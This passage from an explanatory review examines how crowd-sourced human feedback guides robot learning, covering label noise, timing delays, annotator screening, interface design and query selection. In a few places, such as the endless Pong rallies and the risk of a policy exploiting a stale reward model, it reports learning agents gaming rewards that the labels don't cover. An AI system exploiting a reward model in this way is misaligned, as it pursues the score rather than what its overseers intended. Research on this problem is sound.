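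*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that learns its policy from human ratings. Like HuGE, it learned more slowly when some of the feedback was random. A test with random noise is therefore not enough to show that separating feedback from the objective helps.

The noise was also fairly mild in that, however strong it is, the state closer to the goal still wins more than half of the comparisons. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and affects the two distances independently. If one state is 0.5 units closer to the goal, about the distance between neighbouring rooms, the annotator makes the wrong choice 36% of the time. If it is 1.6 units closer, the error rate is 13%.

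Random errors also automatically reduce the feedback's influence in HuGE, because they shrink the gaps between estimated distances just as they shrink the gaps between reward scores. If the labels were completely random, the gaps would average zero, and the robot would choose each visited state about equally often.

Systematic errors don't have this effect, and the four-room task shows how they could arise. The goal is in the room next to the robot's starting room, but a wall separates them, so the robot has to go through the other two rooms. Someone who judges by straight-line distance will think the starting room, about 0.5 units from the goal, is closer than the next room on the route, which is about 0.7 away. Along the route, the distances are about 1.5 and 1.0. If most annotators made this mistake, their labels would keep directing the robot back to its starting room.

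How much such a mistake slows learning depends on α. Suppose the goal selector ranks the three states from the table in exactly the wrong order. The robot still explores from the best state 9% of the time at α = 1, but only about once in 22,000 attempts at α = 5. Mathematically, learning has still only slowed down, but no physical robot could practise for long enough to learn at that rate.

Tasks with several stages make the problem worse. Suppose random movements from the right place open the next kitchen door once in 50 attempts. With good guidance, opening three doors in order takes about 150 attempts on average, because the robot can return to a state with one or two doors already open. If it always started over, it would have to open all three in a single attempt, which would happen once in 125,000 attempts with the same odds for each door.

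The four-room task is also easy enough that exploration worked fairly well without human guidance. A method that returned to the least-visited places ended 0.13 units from the goal on average, compared with 0.02 for HuGE and 1.15 for GCSL. Torne and colleagues didn't run this method on the other five tasks, so their results don't show whether a robot with useless labels would ever finish stacking the blocks.

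### Tasks without a goal state

Using feedback as guidance also requires a definition of success that doesn't come from the labels. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that the most common form of hindsight relabelling assumes each goal is either achieved or not, and that there is a known way to tell which goal a state achieves. Opening a microwave meets both conditions, but walking gracefully doesn't, because grace depends on more than a single state.

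The same problem affects tasks where the route matters. Suppose a robot puts a plate in the right place but swings it past someone's face on the way. If the goal state describes only the plate's final position, relabelling treats the attempt as a success and teaches the policy to copy it. Annotators who compare single images may never see the dangerous movement, and even if they did, their labels would only affect where the robot explored next.

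Separating feedback from the objective therefore limits the influence of people's preferences as well as their mistakes. This helps when everyone agrees on the goal and the labels only guide the robot toward it, but it is a drawback when people are supposed to decide what the robot should do. In the cup example, a crowd could help the robot find a route across the room, but the designer would have to decide how much spilling is acceptable.

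Another option is to combine guidance with a separate reward, if the task has one. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, in which a person indicates how an action should change, for example by choosing from a few options. A learned model can then give this feedback in the person's place in new situations. The task's own reward still measures success and reduces how much human input the robot needs. But this brings back the work of writing a reward.

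### Can relabelling itself go wrong?

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that hindsight relabelling can make a policy worse even with a clear goal state, and that repeating the process can make it worse each time. The problem comes from pooling attempts at different goals, and neither more data nor a larger network can fix it.

Suppose a robot can push a ball left towards box A or right towards box B. The ball goes into the box it was pushed towards 80% of the time and into the other box otherwise. Under its current policy, the robot pushes left for 90% of requests for A and right for 90% of requests for B. It gets equal numbers of both requests.

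Half of all pushes therefore go left, and half of the balls end up in A. Of the balls in A, 80% got there by a left push and 20% by a right push. Hindsight relabelling treats all these pushes as good examples of reaching A. The new policy copies them, so when asked for A it pushes left 80% of the time, down from 90%. The success rate falls from 74% to 68%. Always pushing left would succeed 80% of the time.

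If the ball always went where it should, every ball in A would have come from a left push, and the policy would learn to push left every time. This fits a later proof by Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, that methods of this kind find optimal policies when each action has a predictable result. They also showed that these methods can stay close to optimal with only a little randomness. With more randomness, a tiny change in the environment can cause a sudden change in performance.

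The proofs cover environments with a finite number of states and don't account for errors from neural networks or limited data. They still help explain why relabelling works in many simulators. Physical robots face less predictable outcomes, such as a bowl rolling or a sock slipping, so the assurance that bad labels only slow learning is weaker for them.

Labels can also influence the policy indirectly by affecting which movements the robot records. Suppose a crowd keeps guiding a robot around the left side of a table when the right side is shorter. Most of the movements it records will go left, and the policy may learn the longer route. The robot can still discover the shorter one, but only if it explores the right side often enough.

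In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) show how hard it can be to correct such a habit. They briefly trained a simulated robot to move right, whatever its goal, and then let it learn to reach goals in every direction. With GCSL, the robot never recovered, because each trip to the right counted as a success for some goal on the right and reinforced the habit.

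Zhang and colleagues' own method did recover. It also learns from the goal the robot was originally supposed to reach, and treats the robot's actions as poor choices if it ended up far from that goal. It learns to measure this distance from the robot's recordings, so it needs no human labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't test HuGE. Its random exploration might also break the habit, but a goal selector that kept choosing places on the right could slow recovery.

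### Other guides

People can also steer a robot towards goals it isn't ready for. In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out that annotators may prefer subgoals close to the final goal, even if the robot has little chance of reaching them. HuGE avoids the most unrealistic subgoals by picking only states the robot has already visited. MENTOR can propose unvisited states, so it needs another safeguard.

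The method divides the work between two policies. The upper policy picks subgoals and learns to maximise the reward predicted by a model trained on annotators' comparisons. The lower policy learns to reach those subgoals through hindsight relabelling. A distance limit keeps the subgoals within reach. The limit rises when the robot reaches most of its subgoals and falls when it often fails. The software measures distance by the number of steps between states in past recordings, and treats any subgoal the robot failed to reach as very far away.

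MENTOR learned faster and more consistently than PEBBLE or hindsight relabelling alone on six simulated tasks. Most of the labels came from a program, so the tests are weak evidence of how it handles human errors. The upper policy still has feedback as its objective, so it could learn to choose bad subgoals if annotators consistently recommended them.

AI models can now do some of the guiding too. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute* (2025), a model that processes images and text chose what a robot should try next. The robot encountered at least as wide a variety of scenes as it did when human experts controlled it, and a wider variety than with standard rewards for novelty. HuGE's annotators, however, judge progress towards a particular goal, which is different from variety.

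*Agentic-VLA* (2026) comes closer to that. It steered a robot towards behaviour that made sense for the task, which improved learning more than novelty rewards did with the same amount of practice. Neither system used a crowd. For tasks with a clear end state, people may therefore be most useful for checking the model's suggestions, especially where the model tends to repeat a mistake.

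## What happens when answers come late, unevenly or not at all?

The timing of feedback can cause three problems. *Reaction delay* occurs when someone judges a robot live and responds a moment late, so the software has to estimate which action the person meant. Comparing recorded clips avoids this delay but not *staleness*, because a label that is correct for its clips may be little guide to what the robot does now. *Uneven supply* occurs when a crowd sends many labels at some hours and none at others. Several systems keep learning through such gaps, but most tests of how timing affects learning use simulated annotators that answer at once.

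### Reacting to a moving robot

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". The program learns to predict these presses, then chooses the action with the highest predicted approval.

If the program acts only every few seconds, it is clear which action a key press refers to. If it acts several times a second, it has moved on to another action by the time the person presses the key. Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds.

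TAMER therefore divides each press among several recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution $f$ for the reaction time. If an action lasted from time $t_s$ to $t_e$ and the press came at $t_f$, the action's share of the credit is

$$c = \int_{t_f-t_e}^{t_f-t_s} f(x)\,dx,$$

which is the probability that the person was reacting to that action.

Suppose a robot takes five actions a second and someone presses "good" at 10.0 seconds. If their reaction time is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the press must refer to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds.

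| When the action took place | Time before the press | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0–9.2 s | 0.8–1.0 s | 0 |
| 9.2–9.4 s | 0.6–0.8 s | ⅓ |
| 9.4–9.6 s | 0.4–0.6 s | ⅓ |
| 9.6–9.8 s | 0.2–0.4 s | ⅓ |
| 9.8–10.0 s | 0–0.2 s | 0 |

If the person meant only one action, two of these three get credit they don't deserve. Over many presses this error tends to average out, because the action that pleases the person is usually among the candidates while its neighbours vary. The error persists if two actions always occur together. For example, if a gripper always closes just after the arm stops, you can't tell from the presses alone which of the two the person liked.

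Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. The car took an action about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed reaction times of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Nineteen people trained cars, which on average earned more total reward over 20 attempts than cars controlled by two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But they didn't test a version without credit splitting, so the results don't show how much it helped.

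The assumed reaction time matters when people wait to see what an action leads to. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to apply the method to an Atari bowling game with about 20 actions a second. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

Warnell and colleagues allowed for this by treating all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. They compared this with a narrower distribution, suggested by Knox and Stone, in which the typical delay is about half a second. Actions two to four seconds before a press get about half of the credit with the wide window, but only around 1% with the narrower distribution. The wide window led to better play in a bowling video game. That was the only task, and the two versions had different trainers (nine and eight people), so this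 is modest evidence about robots.

A wide window also makes the feedback less precise, since each press applies to about 76 actions. The bowling program could still learn because each trainer supplied around 1,000 presses in 15 minutes. Six of the nine programs trained with the wide window ended up bowling better than their trainers.

*Deep TAMER* also changed how the software learns from a press. TAMER compares the press with the weighted average of its predictions for the candidate actions, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately. If a press is worth 1 and the predictions for three equally weighted actions are 2, 1 and 0, TAMER changes nothing because their average is 1. Deep TAMER lowers the 2 and raises the 0.

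### Why recorded clips avoid the problem

When annotators compare recorded clips, the software can match each label to the clips it sent, even if the answer takes three hours. Annotators can also watch a clip to the end before deciding, whereas waiting made the bowling trainers' presses harder to interpret.

Some ambiguity remains because a label applies to the whole clip. If a robot reaches for a cup, wobbles and grasps it in a two-second clip, the label doesn't show which of these actions the annotator liked. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons, but the annotator's reaction time no longer adds to the ambiguity.

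People's standards can also change during live feedback, and comparisons help with this too. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as a program improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) points out that TAMER assumes feedback doesn't depend on the current policy, so it can't properly handle trainers who give less praise as a behaviour becomes familiar.

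Someone who judges a robot relative to its current ability might rate its first wobbly step "good" on Monday and the same step "bad" on Friday, leaving the software with two contradictory records of one movement. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that such feedback is closer to an "advantage" than to a fixed reward. An advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy would normally achieve, so it changes as the policy improves.

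An annotator who sees two clips side by side compares them with each other. Someone who prefers a firm step to a wobbly one should give the same answer on different days. The label therefore stays correct as the robot improves, although it may become less useful.

### True but out of date

Suppose a reward model has learned from 300 labels that shuffling towards a door is better than lying on the floor. By the afternoon the robot can walk, and it now matters whether it pushes the door with its hand or rams it with its shoulder. The labels are still correct, but none of them covers this choice. The reward model's scores for the two actions are therefore little more than guesses, but the policy will still maximise them.

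Christiano and colleagues tested an extreme case by collecting all the labels at the start of training, which produced the endless Pong rallies described earlier. A program supplied the labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. It answered immediately and always according to the reference reward, so neither human error nor slow answers can explain the failures. They occurred because the policy began to behave in ways that the labels didn't cover.

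How quickly a label becomes stale depends on how fast the policy changes. A simulated robot can usually practise much more in an hour than a physical one, so an hour's delay is likely to matter more in simulation. A delay also matters more early in training, when the policy changes fastest.

This is one reason for asking fewer questions as training goes on. In Christiano and colleagues' schedule, the rate of questions is inversely proportional to the amount of practice so far. If the rate after $t$ steps is $k/t$, the number of labels collected while total practice doubles from $T$ to $2T$ is

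$$\int_T^{2T} \frac{k}{t}\,dt = k\ln 2,$$

which doesn't depend on $T$. A robot that gets 100 labels between its first and second million steps also gets 100 between its second and fourth million, and another 100 between its fourth and eighth.

Old labels are still worth keeping. Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, which helps keep the scores for early mistakes low in case the policy returns to them. PEBBLE addresses a different problem, out-of-date scores, by rescoring stored experience, but rescoring can't supply labels for behaviour that nobody has judged.

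Labels for HuGE probably stay useful longer, because they concern how close a state is to a fixed goal. If a kitchen with the microwave open is closer to the goal than one with everything shut, that remains true however the robot learns to open the microwave. The goal selector can still give poor estimates for states unlike any that people have compared.

### Bursts, gaps and silence

Most people answer when they are awake and free. The 109 volunteers who taught HuGE's simulated robot could give labels at any time of day, and 45 of them lived in the United States, 33 in Spain and nine in India. When it is 4 a.m. in Spain, it is 10 p.m. in New York and already morning in India, so a crowd like this can cover more of the day than one from a single country. It can still leave quiet hours, especially if most members live in a few time zones.

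In the HuGE and GEAR experiments on physical robots, the average gap between labels was 18 seconds for the arm that pushed a bowl, about a minute for the TurtleBot, and between 9 and 14 minutes for the arm that moved socks, which had only one annotator. These averages don't show how regularly answers arrived, and neither paper reports how long people took to answer after a state became available for comparison.

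Bursts of labels can distort the reward model because the usual loss counts every label equally. An hour that brings 100 labels has ten times the influence of one that brings 10. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a better system for outsourcing the work could reduce this unevenness. A designer could also spread the questions in a burst over clips from the whole day, or give each hour's labels the same total weight.

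During a gap in feedback, software can reuse the feedback it already has. Deep TAMER stores each of the trainer's key presses with the actions it might refer to, and learns from this store every ten steps. Trainers pressed a key only about once every 25 steps, so without the store it would have had nothing to learn from for most of the training time.

Silence is hard to interpret because a person who presses nothing may be satisfied, distracted or out of the room. Knox and Stone made TAMER skip the update when there is no press, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. This also makes sense for a remote crowd. If the software treated every unanswered comparison as a tie, a night without answers would train the reward model to rate all of the robot's behaviour as equally good.

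### Keeping the robot at work

Christiano and colleagues ran the robot's practice, the labelling and the reward model's training as separate processes, so that none had to wait for the others. If the annotators stop answering overnight, the robot keeps practising with the last version of the reward model, whereas the simplest learning loop would leave it idle until someone answered.

Training the policy while waiting for new labels prevents idleness but can make staleness worse. The longer the policy trains on an unchanged reward model, the more chance it has to find behaviour that the model overrates. After practising all night, a robot may have a high predicted score even though it has learned a bad habit. Limiting how much the policy may change between batches of labels could reduce this risk, but it would slow learning.

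HuGE is less exposed to this problem because its policy learns from the robot's movements. The version that Torne and colleagues used with real people still paused after every 50 attempts to ask for 20 labels. If nobody responded within 30 seconds of seeing a comparison, it skipped the rest of the batch and went back to training.

The volunteers averaged less than four seconds per label, so a full batch would take at most about 80 seconds at that pace. If no annotator were present, the robot would lose 30 seconds every 50 attempts, or ten minutes over 1,000 attempts. The rule limits the time lost to absent annotators, but it also discards the rest of a batch when someone takes a long time over one question.

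Both designs depend on a reward model or goal selector that can apply old answers to new behaviour when nobody is available to judge it.

### How often should the robot ask?

Torne and colleagues tested intervals of 1, 15, 100 and 500 attempts between batches of questions on the four-room task, with a simulated annotator. With longer intervals, the robot needed fewer labels but more practice to succeed.

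They also varied the batch size. With 5, 20 or 100 labels per batch, the robot needed about the same amount of practice, so labels beyond the first five added little. With only one label per batch, it did much worse, probably because one comparison gives the goal selector too little information about the states reached since the previous batch.

These results affect how many labels to budget for. Over 1,000 attempts, asking for five labels after every 15 attempts takes about 330 labels, while asking for five after every 100 takes 50. Asking for 100 labels after every 15 attempts would take about 6,600. The results also suggest that many answers arriving at once may help little more than a handful would, at least if they all concern the same stage of learning.

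The best interval between questions depends on whether labels or robot time is scarcer. Torne and colleagues suggest asking less often in simulation, where attempts are quick and easy to run, and more often on a physical robot, where practice is usually the bottleneck.

GEAR showed the same trade-off in a similar test, apparently also with simulated labels. When Balsells and colleagues asked for labels less often, the robot generally needed fewer in total but took longer to start succeeding, and asking too rarely made learning markedly slower.

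A learned goal selector is also more useful when questions are far apart. These tests compared it with DDL, in which a person directly chooses the state to aim for. The selector needed 40% fewer labels than DDL when questions came every 15 or 100 attempts and 59% fewer when they came every 500. DDL also failed more often as the interval grew, in two of four runs at 100 attempts and three of four at 500. Because the 59% figure comes from a single successful DDL run, the failures are stronger evidence for the goal selector than the exact percentage.

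### When the answers stop

Torne and colleagues tested what happens if the crowd stops answering partway through the four-room task. When the robot entered one of the rooms before the goal, they stopped training the goal selector and gave it no more labels.

The robot still learned to reach the goal, but it needed more practice when the freeze came earlier. The size of the slowdown is less clear. Torne and colleagues say in one passage that learning was much slower, but in another that the robot still found a successful policy quickly when the freeze came in the second room.

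Learning could continue for several reasons. The frozen selector gave useful estimates for some states beyond those it had learned from. Random exploration sometimes took the robot further, and hindsight relabelling let the policy learn from wherever the robot ended up. Once the robot had visited the goal room, the software might also choose a state there as the next breadcrumb.

Another test covered comparisons that people leave unanswered because the two states look equally good. The simulated annotator answered only if one state was closer to the goal than the other by at least a set threshold. When the threshold was about the distance between neighbouring rooms, the labels gave little information beyond which room was better. Learning became clearly slower, and larger thresholds made the slowdown worse.

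These results are encouraging for systems that use feedback only to guide exploration. They don't apply to systems that maximise a learned reward, as the failures with Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models showed. Even for HuGE, the evidence comes only from the four-room task, which is fairly easy to explore without guidance.

### Delay in recent research

Little research from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how delayed labels from a real crowd affect a robot's learning. The word "asynchronous" can be misleading in recent robotics papers. In *DEFLECT* (2026), for example, it refers to the robot's own computing time. A large model starts calculating the next actions from one camera image, and by the time the model finishes, the robot has already moved.

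The closest recent work concerns people who take control of a robot too late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, write that such delays are probably common but that research has largely not addressed them. In their example, a vehicle drifts off its path and an expert takes over just before it hits a tree. The policy learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but may not learn to stay on the path.

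In experiments with simulated driving and a simulated humanoid, the policy learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones. The human experts were sometimes late without being asked to be. Some didn't react in time, and others waited to see whether the vehicle would recover by itself. In a few cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

Zhu and colleagues model the delay as tolerance for error. An expert takes over once the errors in a recent stretch of behaviour add up to more than a threshold, which is higher when the expert is distracted. After each takeover, the expert roughly estimates how much error they let pass. The software then uses the Bradley–Terry model to learn a cost for each action by comparing stretches of behaviour.

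The experts' thresholds determine which pairs of stretches the software can compare. If an expert with a threshold of 20 takes over during one stretch and an expert with a threshold of 5 lets another pass, the first stretch has a cost above 20 and the second a cost of at most 5, so the first is worse. If instead the expert with the threshold of 5 takes over and the one with 20 does not, the costs could be 6 and 19 or 6 and 2. The software can't tell which stretch is worse, so it leaves the pair out.

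The policy then learns both to copy the expert's actions and to avoid penalized ones, even where no expert took over. This reduced crashes and outperformed methods that ignored the delay. Unlike TAMER, the method learns from silence, because it assumes that someone is watching and would eventually step in. That is a reasonable assumption for a supervisor at the controls, but not for a crowd, because at times no one may be watching.

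Researchers could measure the effect of delay in a crowd without a new learning algorithm. They could record when real annotators receive and answer questions, then have a simulated annotator give perfect labels on the same timetable. Comparing the resulting policy with one trained on instant answers would separate the effect of delay from the effect of error. The HuGE and GEAR tests varied the interval between questions but kept it regular, so they don't show how a burst of feedback followed by a night with none would affect learning.

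## How should the questions, the interface and the recruitment be designed?

A project can prevent many bad labels before they reach the learning algorithm. Questions with known answers catch careless workers, worked examples show people what to look for, and a good interface draws attention to details they would otherwise miss. With a fixed budget, labelling many comparisons once each usually improves a reward model more than labelling a few several times. Much of the evidence on screening and interfaces comes from studies with real people, but these mostly measured whether annotators agreed with experts or with their own earlier answers, and less often whether the robot learned better.

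### Testing the workers

Balsells and colleagues screened the Mechanical Turk workers who guided GEAR. Workers needed a qualification that Amazon gives to people with a good record of accepted work. Each then answered 12 questions, four about a control task with known answers and eight about the robot's actual task. To pass, they had to answer every question, with at most one mistake and one "I don't know" on the control questions. The pay was $0.50 for about two minutes, or $15 an hour.

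In one simulated experiment, 12 of the 78 workers failed and were rejected. The other 66 supplied 445 labels at about 7 cents per label, or about 9 cents if the rejected workers were also paid.

Four control questions are a fairly weak test. The table shows how often annotators of different accuracy would pass, assuming they always choose one of the two states.

| Annotator's accuracy | Four questions, one mistake allowed | Ten questions, two mistakes allowed |
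|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 31% | 5% |
| 80% | 82% | 68% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% |

A ten-question test would stop nearly all the guessers but take up most of a two-minute session. A longer test makes more sense for workers who come back, because they need to pass it only once.

Balsells and colleagues also compared labels from four sources on this task: the 66 workers, 29 people from a university mailing list (mostly experts in computer science or robotics), one acquaintance with no technical background, and one expert who knew the algorithm well. The robot learned successfully from all four, and labels from non-experts did not make it perform worse.

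This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter. The robot only had to move between rooms, which takes no technical knowledge to judge, and GEAR uses labels only to guide exploration. The amount of feedback also varied, from 327 labels for the single non-expert to 752 for the group of experts.

### Instructions and worked examples

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) prepared their annotators as well as testing them. Uni-RLHF is a web platform that shows clips to many annotators at once and converts their answers into a standard format for training. About 100 paid workers with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning used it to label recordings from 30 tasks.

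Before starting a task, each annotator read the criteria for judging it and studied five comparisons that the researchers had answered and explained. For Atari games, the researchers also asked annotators to play for at least ten minutes. During the work, the researchers mixed in questions that experts had already answered and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They looked for common problems and improved the instructions.

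To test these steps, Yuan and colleagues had experts label 300 clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 clips each under three conditions. Agreement with the experts rose when workers saw the examples, and rose again to 98% with the filter.

However, the driving instructions were almost a formula. A car that finished beat one that didn't, and a car that crashed or left the road lost to one that did neither. Otherwise the faster car won, unless their average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second, a difference that is hard to judge by eye. People would probably agree less on whether a robot moves gracefully. The filter also raises agreement partly because it removes labels from people who disagree with the experts.

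The resulting labels were good enough to train policies. On three driving tasks, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for those trained on a program's labels and 70% for those trained on a hand-coded reward with eight terms. On simulated robot-hand tasks, where a score of 100 is expert level, policies averaged 49 with crowd labels, 53 with the program's labels and 59 with the hand-coded reward. These averages come from three runs per task, and they don't show how much the filter contributed.

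### Screening and unusual aims

A known-answer test can remove people who answer carefully but want something different from the researchers. This is unlikely with GEAR's questions about which of two states was closer to a goal. But Yuan and colleagues meant their filter to align the crowd's intentions with the experts'. Their instructions for a walking robot, like those for *Preference Transformer*, ranked steadiness above distance. Someone who cared only about distance would fail a test based on that rule.

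Such a test is appropriate if the researchers have already decided what the robot should do, but not if they want to learn what people prefer. Suppose a test question compares a fast delivery that spills a few drops with a slow one that spills nothing, and the "correct" answer is the fast one. Anyone who would sincerely rather wait than have a spill will fail. A better question would compare a delivered cup with one smashed on the floor, because almost nobody answering sincerely would choose the smashed cup.

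Repeating a question tests whether workers are paying attention, without assuming what they want the robot to do. The carpet owner will choose the careful delivery both times, while someone who guesses will give the same answer half the time. The software should swap the positions of the two clips when it repeats a question, because otherwise a worker who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

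### Helping people see the difference

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) used repeated questions to measure the effect of a better interface. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a simulated robot arm moving cans from a table to a bin. Participants had overlooked details, lost concentration and changed their criteria. One considered it essential not to knock a can over, because he thought the robot probably couldn't pick it up again. After he saw the robot pick up a fallen can, collisions mattered less to him. His early and late labels therefore followed different standards, even if he made no careless mistakes.

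FARPLS, the interface that Lyu and colleagues built, shows two videos side by side and adds several aids:

- Buttons replay key moments, such as a collision, the pick-up or the release of the can.
- Charts show the feature on which each recording is most unusual, such as the length of the arm's path, and how it compares with the other recordings.
- The first comparisons cover a wide range of behaviour, so that people can settle on their criteria before facing harder choices.
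- After about every ten comparisons, the system repeats an earlier one. It then praises a consistent answer, or suggests a break after an inconsistent one.

In the main study, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface. Each judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. FARPLS users gave the same answer to 89% of the repeats, compared with 79% for the plain interface, but took 31 minutes instead of 23. They found the work less boring, but mental effort and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

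These figures allow a rough estimate of whether the extra time was worthwhile. Suppose that each answer has the same chance ε of being a random flip and that there are no ties. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability

$$c = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 2c-1.$$

The left side of the second equation is the information in a label about a close pair, as a fraction of what a label without flips would give. It rises from 0.58 with the plain interface to 0.78 with FARPLS, a 34% increase. But each label takes 39% longer with FARPLS, so the two interfaces provide about the same information per hour. FARPLS is therefore most useful when good clips are scarcer than annotators' time. It may also do better in long sessions, because its users' labelling times fell more sharply with practice.

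This estimate doesn't account for details that people miss every time. Of the 21 people who used the plain interface, 18 overlooked power use, 14 overlooked contact force and eight overlooked the angle between gripper and can. Someone who never notices a tilted can will answer consistently, but their labels won't reflect the tilt.

The charts could also change what people want. An annotator who never cared about efficient movements may start to prefer them after seeing a chart of power use. Lyu and colleagues didn't check the labels against correct answers or train a reward model on them, so it isn't known whether the robot would learn better. They also tested all the aids together, so the results don't show which one improved consistency.

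### Clip length and camera angle

A longer clip can make a difference easier to see. A robot that walks 0.1 metres per second faster is 10 centimetres ahead after one second and 40 centimetres ahead after four. However, the label then covers more actions, and the reward model has to infer which of them mattered. Yuan and colleagues used four-second clips for walking and running robots and clips of just over three seconds for robot hands. Lyu and colleagues showed complete attempts of up to about eight seconds.

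Neither team measured how clip length affects errors. A sensible compromise is for clips to show the outcome people need to judge and as little else as possible. To judge a grasp, for example, people need to see whether the mug stays in the hand when the arm lifts it.

The camera angle matters because it limits what people can judge. All 12 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed preferred to watch the videos from the front. But FARPLS takes its picture of each key moment from the camera that shows it best, such as an overhead camera to show how far a can is from the table's edge.

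A second camera angle could also show when a hand is only in front of the object, not gripping it. If each of two cameras independently misses 20% of failed grasps, only 4% are missed by both. Watching everything twice would slow people down, so an interface could show the second view only at the moment of contact.

### "Equal", "I don't know" and grades

"Equal" and "I don't know" should be separate answers because they affect the reward model's training differently. The usual loss counts "equal" as half a label for each clip, which pulls their scores together. If clip A leads clip B by 2 points, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 88%, and an "equal" answer narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.88 − 0.5, or 0.38. "I don't know" has no effect if the software discards it.

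Suppose A is a real grasp and B is a fake one, but the camera hides the difference. An annotator who has to choose will guess. On average, guesses pull the two scores together just as answering "equal" does, but with more noise. Answering "I don't know" leaves the scores unchanged until someone gets a better view.

GEAR's interface lets people say that they can't judge. In the simulated experiment, 66 workers answering eight main questions each should have produced 528 labels, but the total was 445. Many of the missing 16% may have been "I don't know" answers, although Balsells and colleagues don't explain the gap.

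Useful information can be lost if annotators answer "equal" to save effort. An annotator who could pick the better clip 60% of the time still provides some evidence by choosing one. Yuan and colleagues therefore told annotators to answer "equal" only if the other rules didn't settle the question.

Grades can record things that comparisons leave out. Uni-RLHF lets annotators rate a single clip as good, average or bad. If two clips both show fake grasps, an annotator can rate both as bad, whereas a comparison records only which is better. But one person's "average" may be another's "good". Uni-RLHF's large experiments used only comparisons, so they don't show whether grades would have produced better robots.

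Uni-RLHF can also split a comparison into several narrower questions, on which people who want different things may still agree. For a two-legged walker, annotators compared two clips separately on speed, stride, preferred leg, body height and resemblance to a human. A policy trained on these answers could change its speed and height on request. For the cup delivery, annotators could say which robot was faster and which spilled less, and each user could choose the balance between the two.

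### One label or three?

Suppose a project can afford 300 labels from people who are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. It could ask 300 questions once each, or ask 100 questions three times each and use the majority answers. A majority of three is right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

| Plan | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Equivalent number of clean labels |
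|---|---|---|---|
| 300 comparisons, one label each | 240 | 60 | 108 |
| 100 comparisons, three labels each | 90 | 10 | 63 |

The last column uses the formula for close pairs, which counts each answer as $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean labels. By this measure, single labels provide 72% more information, and they also cover three times as many comparisons. Their information advantage grows with annotator accuracy, from 37% at an accuracy of 60% to 150% at 95%.

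This calculation assumes that the reward model can average out errors across similar clips. Three labels per comparison may be better if the model would otherwise memorise individual mistakes, or if the robot has produced only 100 comparisons worth asking about. Repeated labels are also useful for test questions, which need reliable answers, and for methods that compare annotators to estimate their reliability or find groups with different aims. Repeating labels doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators make.

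The three votes also contain information that the majority answer discards. In the example, about 52 of the 100 comparisons get unanimous answers, which are right 98% of the time. The other 48 split two to one, and the majority is then right only 80% of the time, no better than a single label. The reward model should therefore be trained on the individual votes, or with less weight on split decisions.

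A project that needs only the majority answers can ask a third person only when the first two disagree. This takes 2.32 labels per comparison on average instead of three, so 300 labels cover 129 comparisons rather than 100.

### Informative questions and answerable ones

Software can also select the comparisons expected to give the reward model the most information. But the comparisons with the most uncertain predictions are often between options of similar quality, which people also find hard to judge. If annotators are right only 55% of the time on such a pair, each label carries 1% as much information as an error-free label would.

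In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık compare three ways of choosing. All three use a set of reward models that fit the existing labels but may disagree about new comparisons. Entropy measures how uncertain their average prediction is. Disagreement measures how much the individual predictions vary. Information gain starts with the entropy and subtracts the uncertainty that the individual models expect to remain:

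$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Here $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to a label for clip A, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_m$ over all $M$ models. In the following examples, half the models make the first prediction and half make the second.

| Predicted chance of a label for A | Entropy | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain |
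|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 65% and 35% | 1.00 | 0.023 | 0.07 |
| 99% and 70% | 0.62 | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 95% and 5% | 1.00 | 0.203 | 0.71 |

In the first row, every model predicts that people will split evenly, so an answer would not favour any model over another. In the last row, the models make confident but opposite predictions, so one answer would strongly favour half of them. Entropy gives these two comparisons the same score. Disagreement correctly ranks the last row above the first, but it also ranks the second row slightly above the third, although the third offers twice the gain.

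Choosing questions by information gain can still yield poor ones, because it relies on the models' predictions of how people will answer. The models may make confident but conflicting predictions about a grasp that annotators can't see.

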